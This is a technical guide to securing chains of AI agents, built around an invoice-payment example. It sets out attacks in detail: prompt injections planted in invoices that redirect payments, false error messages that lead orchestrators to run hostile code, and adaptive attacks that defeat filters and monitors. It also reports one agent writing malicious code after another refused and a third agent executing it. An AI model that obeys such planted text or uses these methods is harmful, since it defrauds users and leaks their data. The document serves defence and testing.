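A prompt injection in an invoice can pass a check of both identities if it steers the orchestrator while it is working for a manager who is entitled to pay, because both are allowed to make payments. The permission stops this attack because it covers only payments to the confirmed supplier account. If it covered "the account shown on the invoice", the attacker could choose the recipient.

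Many companies keep credentials away from agents by using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to an agent's outgoing request. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software, in which one agent was asked only to complete a form for a fictitious business and entered its passwords, keys and a GitHub access token into a visible field. Another gave the testers a token and then warned that somebody should revoke it. A proxy prevents this kind of disclosure, but Thakker warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy itself. The proxy has to identify each agent and restrict where that agent may send requests.

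### NIST's ten tenets

On 27 October, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The table groups the principles' main requirements, following Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and applies them to the invoice chain.

| Requirement | In the invoice chain |
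|---|---|
| Every agent has its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it | The orchestrator does not log in as the manager, and the bank can find out who is responsible for it |
| Authority passes by delegation, and access is minimal, temporary and revocable | The payment agent gets a token for one payment, which expires today |
| People become involved when the stakes rise | A clerk approves a payment to a new account |
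| What an agent may do is separate from what it decides to try, and access decisions are deterministic | Fixed rules in the payment system reach the same decision however the agent words its request |
| A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows its actions | The orchestrator can't delete the entry for a payment |

The tenets address four threats: impersonation, stolen credentials, prompt injection and privilege creep, the build-up of rights that an agent no longer needs. No tenet is sufficient alone. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, minimal access, separate policy and deterministic decisions. If the manager delegates properly but grants access to every supplier's account, an attacker can still redirect the payment.

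NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its August post describes some of the gaps. A company can register the agents it runs, but a bank serving the public has little control over its customers' agents. If customers give their passwords to those agents, the bank may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Work on separate login devices for agents, tied to the identity of their user, is still at an early stage. The tenets are also design principles, drawn partly from more than 600 consultation responses, not findings from tests of how much harm each one prevents.

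### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues considered this most worthwhile for systems that can have a large effect, for example by making payments.

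South and colleagues' *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) focuses on the link between an agent and its user. It extends OAuth 2.0 and the related login standard OpenID Connect with three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links them and states what the user permits. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce.

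The bank needs both an identifier and a delegation token. It can use a well-documented identifier to find out whom to call when the orchestrator starts sending hundreds of requests, but not whether the manager approved any of them. A delegation token proves that the manager gave permission, but the agent may still have a poor safety record. The two proposals are complementary, and Chan is an author of both papers.

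Each has a weak point. An identifier works only if the bank can tell one agent from another. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, notes that somebody can copy an agent many times and that old identities may remain usable after the agent is gone. It also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same, which can happen when a provider replaces the model behind a service. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the consultation paper that preceded the tenets, was still asking what information an agent's identity must contain and whether it should be permanent or specific to a task.

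The weak point of authenticated delegation is translating instructions into rules. "Pay our usual supplier this month's bill" doesn't specify an account or an amount. If a language model fills these in incorrectly, the error becomes part of a signed permission. The manager should therefore see and approve the structured version, with the supplier, account and limit, before the server issues a token.

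### What subagents inherit

An orchestrator may also create helpers, called subagents, for parts of a job. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied what subagents receive from the agent that creates them. They assumed that an attacker had already compromised one agent and examined how the damage could spread. They defined rules for which memory and tools each agent should have and which other agents it may stop, then compared three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, with those rules. They also built working attacks on a standard OpenClaw installation and confirmed the results with models from five more vendors.

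| Weakness | What Cai and colleagues found | Possible effect on the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Too much memory | A subagent can receive its parent's whole chat history, tool settings and login profiles | A malicious instruction from one invoice reaches every helper |
| Too many tools | OpenClaw's subagents get every tool except four for managing sessions | A helper that only has to find a date can run commands on the computer |
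| Outdated memory | A subagent keeps the copy it received when it was created | A helper uses an old account number after the orchestrator has corrected it |
| Power over others | A subagent can stop another that has the same parent | A manipulated helper stops the one that checks accounts |

Not every framework has all four weaknesses. In the last attack, a subagent that holds a continuing conversation stops one working on a single task. Hermes and Agent Zero create only single-task subagents, so that attack is impossible there. Single-task subagents inherit a malicious instruction only if it is in the prompt that starts them. The attacks show what is possible after a compromise, but not how often it happens.

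As a defence, Cai and colleagues propose a central registry that records each subagent's tools and powers at its creation. Ordinary software checks every action against this record. Nobody can change the record afterwards, and an agent cannot give a subagent any power it lacks itself. These rules prevent a subagent from gaining new powers, but they have drawbacks. An orchestrator must be able to make payments before it can create a subagent that makes them, so the agents at the top accumulate authority. And if the buyer wants to reduce a subagent's powers during a job, it has to stop that subagent and create another.

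They also propose labelling parts of the parent's memory by sensitivity, so that each subagent receives only what its role allows. This protects secrets better than it protects against malicious instructions. An invoice from outside the company would probably be labelled "public", the lowest level, so every subagent could read it and any malicious instructions it contained. The labels would also need to record how much the company trusts the source.

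The proposed remedy for outdated memory is a shared list of withdrawn items that each subagent checks before acting. This can stop existing subagents from following a malicious instruction, but only after someone has found the instruction.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Stolen tokens can do a lot of damage without any mistake by an AI model, as an attack in August 2025 showed. Drift, an AI chat service from Salesloft that talks to visitors on its customers' websites, held OAuth tokens for many customers' accounts with Salesforce, whose software stores sales and support records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from these accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

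The attackers then searched the exported data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its access tokens in the data and replaced them. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

Each Salesforce account received a valid token from an integration the customer had approved, so a check on the last caller passed. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, since a chat service may need to add a sales contact but not to read years of support cases. Tying the tokens to keys would have helped against an attacker who had only copied them, but less against one who had also taken control of the machine with the keys. There were so many victims because one supplier stored so many customers' tokens. The buyer should therefore ask the document reader's provider which tokens it stores and how quickly it can revoke them all.

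### The revocation gap

Revoking a token does not always stop it from working. Suppose the authorisation server issues a one-hour token at 10:00, and the manager withdraws the permission at 10:10. If the bank checks tokens offline, it looks only at the signature and the expiry time, so anyone who has the token and its key can use it until 11:00.

Delegation can lengthen the gap. If the orchestrator obtained a fresh one-hour token for the payment agent at 10:09, that token would work until 11:09, 59 minutes after the withdrawal. A derived token should therefore never expire later than the original, and revoking the original should also revoke every token derived from it.

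The bank can shorten the gap by accepting only short-lived tokens, or close most of it by checking every payment with the authorisation server. The table shows how many requests each choice creates for one service working for eight hours.

| Method | Longest use after revocation | Requests to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Offline check, one-hour tokens | 60 minutes | 8 |
| Offline check, five-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 96 |
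| Offline check, one-minute tokens | 1 minute | 480 |
| Online check | Until the next check | One per payment |

More frequent contact also makes the bank more dependent on the server. With five-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage stops all payments once the existing tokens expire. If the bank checks every payment online, an outage stops payments immediately. At 50 milliseconds each, online checks also add ten seconds to a job with 200 tool calls, but hardly anything to a single payment.

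Short-lived access tokens also protect less if the agent holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens. Thakker calls the refresh token a long-lived secret in effect. If a payment waits in the bank's queue for two days, the bank must check the agent's authority again just before it sends the money, because that authority may have been withdrawn since the first check.

For payments, limiting the amount may protect the buyer more than shortening the permission's lifetime. A hijacked agent can make many payments in five minutes, but the manager's permission allows only one, to a known supplier, so misusing it can cost at most 5,000 euros. Online checks make more sense for permissions that don't cap the loss, such as access to customer records.

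Companies also have to notice the problem and know what to revoke. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling access to other programs, cites a survey by the security company Kiteworks in which 60% of organisations said they could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Both companies sell products meant to address this problem, so the figure may be too high.

Traceable identities reduce privacy. If every token carries the manager's name, the providers of the reader and the checker can see who approves which payments. The authorisation server can instead give each provider a different reference number for the same manager and keep the list that matches those numbers to the name. An investigator can then ask the buyer for the name, but the providers can't combine their records to follow one person. Online checks raise a similar problem, because the operator of the server that answers them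 can see when and where an agent acts.

Asking the manager to approve every step would give more control, but the manager may stop looking closely. NIST points to work on approving a whole plan at once. In the invoice chain, the manager could approve the supplier, the account and the limit together, and the system would request approval again only if one of them changed.

### Keeping the user's purpose through several hand-overs

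The manager wants to pay for goods that the company has received, but the request that reaches the bank specifies only a payment of 4,800 euros to a valid account. If the warehouse returned the goods yesterday, the payment is wrong even though every token is valid and the payment is within every limit. In PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*, Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek describes the same gap between what an agent is authorised to do and what it should do.

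The buyer can turn part of the purpose into conditions that software can check. The manager's permission could include the purchase order number and require that the goods have arrived and not been returned. Each narrower token would repeat those conditions. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a proposed standard for carrying this kind of context through a series of calls. But it is meant for services within one trusted domain, and the buyer and the bank are in different ones.

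Some purposes can't be reduced to fields. If the manager asks for "a suitable hotel near the trade fair", each service has to interpret "suitable", and a later service may see only an earlier one's summary. The orchestrator could send the manager's original words, signed, with every request, so the booking service can check its choice against them. But a language model would probably have to do that check, and it can misinterpret the request or be misled by planted text. Every provider would also see what the manager wrote, which might include the reason for the trip.

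The bank cannot judge the purpose of a payment for goods that have been returned, because the buyer has the relevant facts. The payment system would have to check the buyer's stock records just before sending the money, and that would help only if someone in the warehouse had already entered the return.

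## Defending against attacks that pass from service to service

An attacker can exploit the gap between what a service is permitted to do and what its user wants. One way is prompt injection, which means planting text that a model treats as a command. The injection is direct if the text comes from the person using the model. It is indirect if the text is in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for somebody else, so the attacker doesn't need an account on the system.

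In the invoice chain, a fraudster could send an invoice in a real supplier's name, with a passage telling any AI that reads it that the supplier has changed banks. The document reader can't pay anyone, so its provider may see little reason to guard it. It returns a summary with the amount, 4,800 euros, and a note that the supplier has a new, verified account. The orchestrator trusts the reader and updates the supplier record. The payment agent then receives an order from the buyer's own orchestrator, finds the account in the record and pays the fraudster.

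The payment agent never saw the hostile passage. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes this as laundering, because the attacker's request looks like the output of a trusted service once the service that read it passes it on. This version of the attack changes the supplier record itself, so limiting the manager's permission to the account in that record doesn't stop it, but confirming every new account by telephone does.

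### Why filtering each message is not enough

A filter is software, often another language model, that inspects a message and blocks it if it looks hostile. A filter at the bank would receive only an ordinary payment order. A filter in front of the reader would receive the hostile passage, but may not be able to tell it from an honest supplier's notice that it has changed banks. Yang and colleagues describe attacks that split an instruction into fragments, each harmless until a later service combines them. Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems*, point out that a summary can dilute a hostile instruction but can also reword it so that the next filter misses it.

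Attackers also get more than one try. If a filter stops 99% of hostile invoices and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

Real attackers also learn from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which revise the hostile text to suit the defence. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from getting round a model's restrictions. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attacks in the original tests of most defences had succeeded almost none of the time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while reading planted text, fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against two defences, one that marks off text from outside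 and one that repeats the user's task after that text. Adaptive attacks succeeded against these two more than 95% of the time.

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen model. The best attack's success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed text to 41.8% with adaptive text.

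Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how well seven models resist them. On each of 100 tasks, sixteen attacking agents shared notes and had up to 320 tries to make the model call an unrelated tool. The calls were not necessarily harmful, so a model could not pass just by recognising harm. The table shows the share of tasks on which five of the models resisted every try.

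| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

A buyer who had tested Argon only with the weaker attacker would have concluded that it was immune. The last three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so a document reader built on one of them could be far easier to hijack than the bank's agent. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so these are not success rates against finished products. With those defences on, attacks in a smaller test of the older Gemini 3.6 Flash still succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

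Filters work better when ordinary software can test for something exact. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A program that checked each answer before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a program could compare an account number with a list of confirmed accounts, but it can't tell whether a note about new bank details is genuine.

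### Where attacks start and where they lead

Yang and colleagues trace each attack from the attacker's position, through the hand-overs it crosses, to the failure it causes. The attacker may control content from outside the system, use the system as an ordinary user, control a member service, or control shared infrastructure such as the orchestrator or the memory. The hand-overs are entry into the system, messages, shared memory, the use of authority, group decisions, and the system's own monitoring. In the invoice fraud, the attacker is outside the system, and the attack enters with the invoice, passes through a message and the shared supplier record, and ends in an unauthorised payment.

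The survey found eight recurring paths, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Result | Paths | Example in the invoice chain |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Harmless-looking inputs combine; hostile influence passes between services or persists in memory | One invoice changes a record that all later jobs consult |
| Distorted group decisions | An attacker changes routes or roles; members coordinate their lies; other members or stored memory steer a service away from its goal | Two compromised services approve the same false account |
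| Leakage | Information reaches a service that should not have it | The checker learns the buyer's prices from a forwarded invoice |
| Misused authority | A request gains power as services delegate it | The reader's note becomes a payment order |
| Loss of availability | An attack ties up shared resources or controls | A hostile service keeps the orchestrator too busy to pay anyone |

Some paths belong in more than one group. For example, an attacker who changes a message's route can spread hostile text or reach a service with more authority.

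The evidence is thinnest for steering and for loss of availability. Studies show that agents can persuade one another, but few show an agent being pushed past an imposed limit with lasting effect. Yang and colleagues list only one study with direct evidence on availability, in which blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent. Of the survey's 197 works, 82 fell outside its main set, which required peer review or at least ten citations.

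Sharma and colleagues call the spread of hostile text from one service to others a cascading injection. They measure it by its blast radius, the number of services that one planted text compromises. Suppose the payment agent trusts n compromised services, and pᵢ is the chance that hostile text from service i takes over the agent. The agent's chance of being compromised is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

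With three compromised services and a 20% chance for each, the formula gives 49%. But it assumes the three chances are independent. If all three services forward the same sentence and the agent's model reacts to it the same way each time, the combined chance stays close to 20%. Sharma and colleagues also compare the spread to an epidemic, because an attack can reach more and more services if each compromised service infects more than one other on average.

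### Keeping untrusted text out of the instructions

CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, doesn't try to recognise hostile text. It keeps all outside text away from the model that plans the job. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how this works for a single agent. Applied to an invoice, the steps would be:

1. A privileged model sees only the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and pays the amount to the confirmed account.
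2. A quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the values that the program needs. It can't call any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with its source and keeps the tags on anything computed from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might refuse to pay an account number that came from an invoice.

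The hostile passage can still make the quarantined model return a wrong amount, but it can't add a step to the program. Only the policies guard against wrong values. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these are Python functions that each examine one call and allow or deny it, so they have no natural way to express a rule about the whole job, such as that every accepted invoice must eventually be paid.

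CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where it may go. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from unauthorized recipients, from integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which labels data as tools read it. FIDES gives the planning model a label that combines the labels of all the data the model has received, and checks each tool call against that label.

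Labels can also spread until every piece of data has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as "label explosion". If the planner has read one untrusted invoice, a strict rule may block every later payment. A person's approval or a signed document from a known source can justify an exception.

CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on each of three agents, planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants over Slack. The database agent and the orchestrator kept to their programs because their planning models never received the planted text. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole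 message, including the planted instruction, as its user's instruction, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker's address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool, if agents can pass the result of one call into the next. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two channels. The instruction channel must not contain anything that depends on a tool's output. The other channel carries all other values in named fields that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. For example, the orchestrator could send "Pay the recipient the stated amount" as the instruction, with the account and the amount in separate fields.

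Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. The attacks came from the benchmark and did not adapt to the defence. CaMeL was also tested without policies, so the lack of successful attacks with multi-CaMeL is weak evidence about attacks that change a value without changing the steps.

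*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran single-agent CaMeL with and without its policies. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. The policies blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. When a user asked an agent without policies to read a file and follow its instructions, the agent wrote a program that turned the file's text into tool calls, which bypassed the separation.

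Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report early case-study results in which CaMeL maintained comparable task performance on AgentDojo. On AssetOpsBench, a test of professional tasks for an orchestrator and four specialised agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a success rate of 0% for CaMeL on another benchmark, AgentDyn, and suggests that CaMeL can't handle tasks that develop over several turns. CaMeL is well suited to paying a routine invoice, which follows a fixed plan, but not to investigating a disputed one, where the next step depends on what the last document contained.

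### Restricting which service may call which

In control-flow hijacking, planted text changes which service the orchestrator calls next. Triedman and colleagues exploited the error messages and status reports that services use to coordinate. In their simplest attack, a user asks the system to open a file. According to a false error message in the file, the user must run the file to get permission to read it. The file-reading agent passes the message on, the orchestrator has another agent run the file, and the attacker's code takes control of the computer.

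Triedman and colleagues tested three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page made them run hostile code 45–64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time for some combinations of model and orchestrator. Earlier forms of indirect prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may differ now.

One agent's refusal did not always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some as an example of a dangerous command. It included a warning not to execute the code, but the code-running agent executed it.

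The defence is to decide, before anyone opens the document, which calls a job needs. For the invoice job, the orchestrator may call the reader, the checker and the payment agent once each, in that order. Ordinary software blocks all other calls, so a false error message can't trigger a call to a service that runs code. The software should also reject unexpected fields in structured messages, because Sharma and colleagues note that these can hide instructions. Yang and colleagues cite later work on control-flow hijacking in which calls are restricted while the job runs.

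*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites results in which Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use, lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests enforced limits on what one agent may delegate to another. It reports that they lowered task success by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

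These gains may not carry over to other systems. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted the main ideas of CaMeL and Progent to agents that run computer commands, and tested each on five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, attack success was indistinguishable from the unprotected baseline. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which left out much of the original CaMeL. Still, a buyer should test the version it will run. Limits on calls also can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as a payment for a false amount.

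### Detecting and isolating compromised services

A monitor can look for services whose behaviour has changed, such as a reader that starts sending messages to new recipients. The orchestrator then stops using the suspect service and revokes its tokens. Yang and colleagues describe monitors that examine message content, a service's history or the pattern of which services contact each other. One defence, SAIGuard, predicts how a message would change the system's state and can block the message before delivery.

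A monitor next to one service can record its behaviour in detail but may miss an attack spread over several services. A central monitor covers more of the attack's path, but it depends on logs that the services supply and is a valuable target for attackers. Neither can reliably detect compromised services that coordinate through harmless-looking messages.

False alarms limit how quickly a monitor can act. If a job involves 200 messages and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, independently, it will raise an alarm in 87% of honest jobs. An attacker could also make an honest checker look suspicious so that the system isolates it. If the buyer has only one document reader, isolating it stops all invoice processing. It is therefore better to suspend the suspect's power to pay or to write to memory first, and to isolate it completely only if further evidence supports the alarm.

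Monitors also need to be tested against adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, PIGuard, which detects planted instructions, was among the defences that looked strongest against fixed attack text. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences in that group.

### Voting when some members are hostile

The buyer could also let several services vote, hoping that the honest ones outnumber the compromised ones. Suppose seven services vote on whether a supplier's old or new account is correct, and three of them are compromised. If the buyer's own orchestrator collects all the votes, the four honest services win as long as all four are right, but if even one of them makes a mistake, the attacker gets the majority.

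Without a trusted counter, the services must reach a decision by exchanging messages, and a hostile service, called a Byzantine member, can send different messages to different members. The classical result is that a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine members only if f is less than n/3. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two, and Yang and colleagues use a group of seven with three Byzantine members as an example without the guarantee.

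Suppose two honest services support the old account and two support the new one. The three hostile services tell the first pair that they support the old account, and the second pair that they support the new one. Each pair counts five votes for its answer. To prevent two conflicting decisions, the group would have to require six votes. But then the hostile services could stay silent and leave only four votes, so the group could never decide.

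With five honest services and two hostile ones, a five-vote rule works. If the honest services split three to two, the hostile ones can vote for both answers and bring the totals to five and four, so only one answer can win. If the honest services agree, they have the five votes they need even if the hostile ones don't vote. Signed votes help expose a member that votes both ways, but they don't remove the one-third limit on hostile members when messages can arrive arbitrarily late.

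Shared models weaken this protection. If each of seven services independently has a 10% chance of obeying a planted text, three or more will obey it 2.6% of the time. If all seven run on the same model and react identically, the chance that three or more obey it rises to 10%. The one-third limit guarantees only that the honest services agree, and honest services that share a model can agree on the wrong account. The guarantee holds only if the group knows who its members are. An attacker who can register ten new services can outnumber the original seven.

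### Checking tools and packages before admission

Tools and software packages can also carry an attack. The orchestrator's model reads the description of every available MCP tool, so a malicious provider can plant an instruction there that takes effect even if no one calls the tool. A malicious package attacks more directly, because its code runs with the permissions of the program that loads it.

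The buyer should keep a list of approved tools and block all others. It can record a cryptographic hash of each tool's code and description, a short fingerprint that changes whenever either does. If the hash changes, the tool should be disabled until someone has reviewed the new version. Before approving a tool, the buyer can run it on an isolated machine with fake invoices and passwords and watch which addresses it contacts. After approval, the tool should be able to reach only the files and addresses it needs, in case the review missed something.

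A matching hash proves only that the code hasn't changed since somebody reviewed it. It can't verify a tool that runs on the provider's own server, because the provider can replace the program and leave the description unchanged. A malicious tool can also work normally during a trial and attack only when it finds a real bank account.

There is little evidence on how well such checks work. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 fixed the set of agents before the test began. The other two let agents create new agents, but under a single administrator.

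The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a list of ten main risks for agents. The list includes compromised tools and suppliers, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, so a buyer can use it to look for gaps in a design. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compared 16 security frameworks with 193 threats and ranked OWASP's work on agents first, with a coverage score of 65.3%. That score can't be the share of threats covered, because the study also found that no framework covers most of any one category. The ranking is weak evidence, since the study used generative AI to draw up the threats and reports an initial review by one certified specialist.

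### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues propose five questions for comparing defences: which path a defence blocks, what it can observe, when it acts, what it has to trust, and what can still be repaired if it fails. The table applies them to the invoice chain.

| Defence | Path blocked | What it observes | When it acts | What it trusts | What can be repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
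| Separate channels for instructions and data | Planted text becomes an instruction | The source of each value | Before each call | The interpreter at every agent | Source tags help to find values from the hostile invoice |
| Limits on calls | Planted text triggers a call outside the plan | Caller, recipient and fields | Before each call | The approved plan and the software that enforces it | The buyer can narrow the plan, but permitted payments may already have gone |
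| Detection and isolation | Hostile text spreads between services | Messages and logs within its reach | Usually after suspicious behaviour | Complete and honest logs | Isolation stops further spread, but false records remain |
| Voting | A minority pushes through a false claim | The votes | Before the group acts | Known members, fewer than a third of them hostile | The group can vote again if the action is reversible |
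| Admission checks | A malicious tool enters | Code, description and behaviour in a trial | Before installation | The reviewers and the trial | The buyer can remove the tool and replace stolen passwords |

The answers can reveal a poor combination of defenses. A monitor and a central checker that rely on the same orchestrator's log both fail if an attacker controls the orchestrator. The call limits that the bank enforces would still work, because the bank's software doesn't need that log.

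### Proving that every route is closed

A defence that blocks one route may leave others open. To prove that planted text can't redirect a payment, the buyer has to list every route by which outside text could affect the payment, and show that each one includes a check that the text can't influence. In the invoice chain, planted text could travel through the reader's summary, an error message, the supplier record, a tool description, or the note that a clerk reads before approving a payment.

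All these routes end at the bank's payment system, so a fixed rule there to pay only confirmed accounts covers them all. The attacker would then have to change the list of confirmed accounts, so the buyer also has to trace every way of changing that list.

The reader, the checker and any subagent with network access can each send a confidential invoice to an outsider. *SafeFlow* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by carrying labels along every message and delegation. It holds back high-risk actions until it has checked the whole route from the source of the data to the action. But labels can't follow data that leaves through a connection the system doesn't control or that is encoded in the timing of messages.

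Multi-CaMeL comes closer to a proof for the steps that agents take. No planning model sees untrusted text, so the agents' programs together form one plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Hostile text can still influence which branch of the plan the agents follow. For example, if the plan has a branch that accepts a new account when the invoice gives one, an attacker can exploit that branch without adding a step to the plan.

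The proof also assumes a strict hierarchy in which every agent runs under the multi-CaMeL interpreter. A buyer can enforce this for its own agents but not for the bank's. The bank's agent could accept the instruction and the values in separate fields, as the protocol requires, then paste both into one prompt the buyer never sees.

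## Testing the composed system

The buyer can't see how the bank's agent builds its prompts, but it can send the agent test payments and check where the money goes. It should test single services first and the whole chain under attack last, so that when a later test fails, it has already ruled out the simpler causes.

| Stage | What the buyer runs | Where a new failure probably lies |
|---|---|---|
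| 1. Each service alone | The reader gets invoices whose correct values a clerk has recorded | In that service |
| 2. Each connected pair | The checker gets the names that the reader actually returns | In the hand-over between the two |
| 3. The whole chain | Invoices go in, and money arrives in a test account | In a check that each service left to another |
| 4. The chain with faults | The buyer swaps a correct total for a wrong one, or delays an answer | In the containment |
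| 5. The chain under attack | A tester hides instructions in invoices and revises them after each failure | In a route that no defence closes |
| 6. All of it again | The same tests after any change of model or interface | In the change |

The pair test is needed because services perform best on clean inputs. The checker, for example, did worse on names from the reader than on typed names. Both services should pass their conformance tests before the pair test.

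In the third stage, the buyer should judge the outcome and ignore the status messages. The test passes if the right account receives 4,800 euros exactly once by the due date. This requires the bank to offer a test environment that runs the same model version as its live service. The invoices should include awkward cases, such as a credit note, a duplicate and a supplier with two bank accounts.

In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a fault and tracks how far it spreads. Waiting for natural faults takes too long, because a reader that is right on 97% of invoices makes only about 30 mistakes in 1,000 runs, and few of any one kind. The tester might insert a wrong but well-formed total, drop the bank's reply after it has paid, restore an outdated supplier record or deliver the same update twice. For each fault, the buyer records whether money moved, which services accepted the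 fault, how many extra calls followed and how long the operator took to notice. The buyer should also run the same invoices without the fault, because if the chain normally succeeds on 93.6% of jobs, about six in every 100 faulted runs would have failed anyway.

The attack tests also need to record more than a final result. Sharma and colleagues propose measuring, for each pair of services, how often hostile text from one gets past the other, and how many hand-overs the text survives. The buyer can use these figures to see which connection to fix. Some hostile text takes effect only after several exchanges, so a test that ends after the first payment may miss it.

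Changing one service can make another fail by altering its inputs. The buyer should therefore repeat every stage of testing after a change, not only the tests of the changed service. Repeating the cheap early stages first saves money, because any failure there has to be fixed before the later stages are worth running.

### Did the connection cause the failure?

To find out whether interaction caused a failure, the buyer runs the same task with the connection removed. Suppose the document reader gets 100 smudged invoices. Working alone, it names the wrong supplier on 18. The buyer then connects it to the supplier checker, which suggests companies with similar names, and the reader names the wrong supplier on 42 of the same invoices.

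The reader makes this mistake on its own, but the connection more than doubled the number of errors. If the two sets of results were independent samples, the 95% range for the true increase would be about 12 to 36 percentage points. The totals show only that between 24 and 42 invoices went wrong solely with the connection in place. The number would be 42 if the checker corrected all 18 of the reader's own mistakes and caused 42 new ones. Comparing the results invoice by invoice gives the exact number and shows whether the buyer should drop the suggestions or keep only the useful ones.

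Now suppose the payment agent, working alone, refuses all 100 orders to pay an unconfirmed account, but carries out 42 of them when the orchestrator attaches the reader's note that the account is "verified". The combination causes the failure, and a better model in either service may not fix it. The buyer could instead stop the note from reaching the payment agent. The agent might still sometimes make this mistake alone, because a service with a failure rate of almost 3% would have a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs. But a 3% failure rate is far too low to explain 42 failures.

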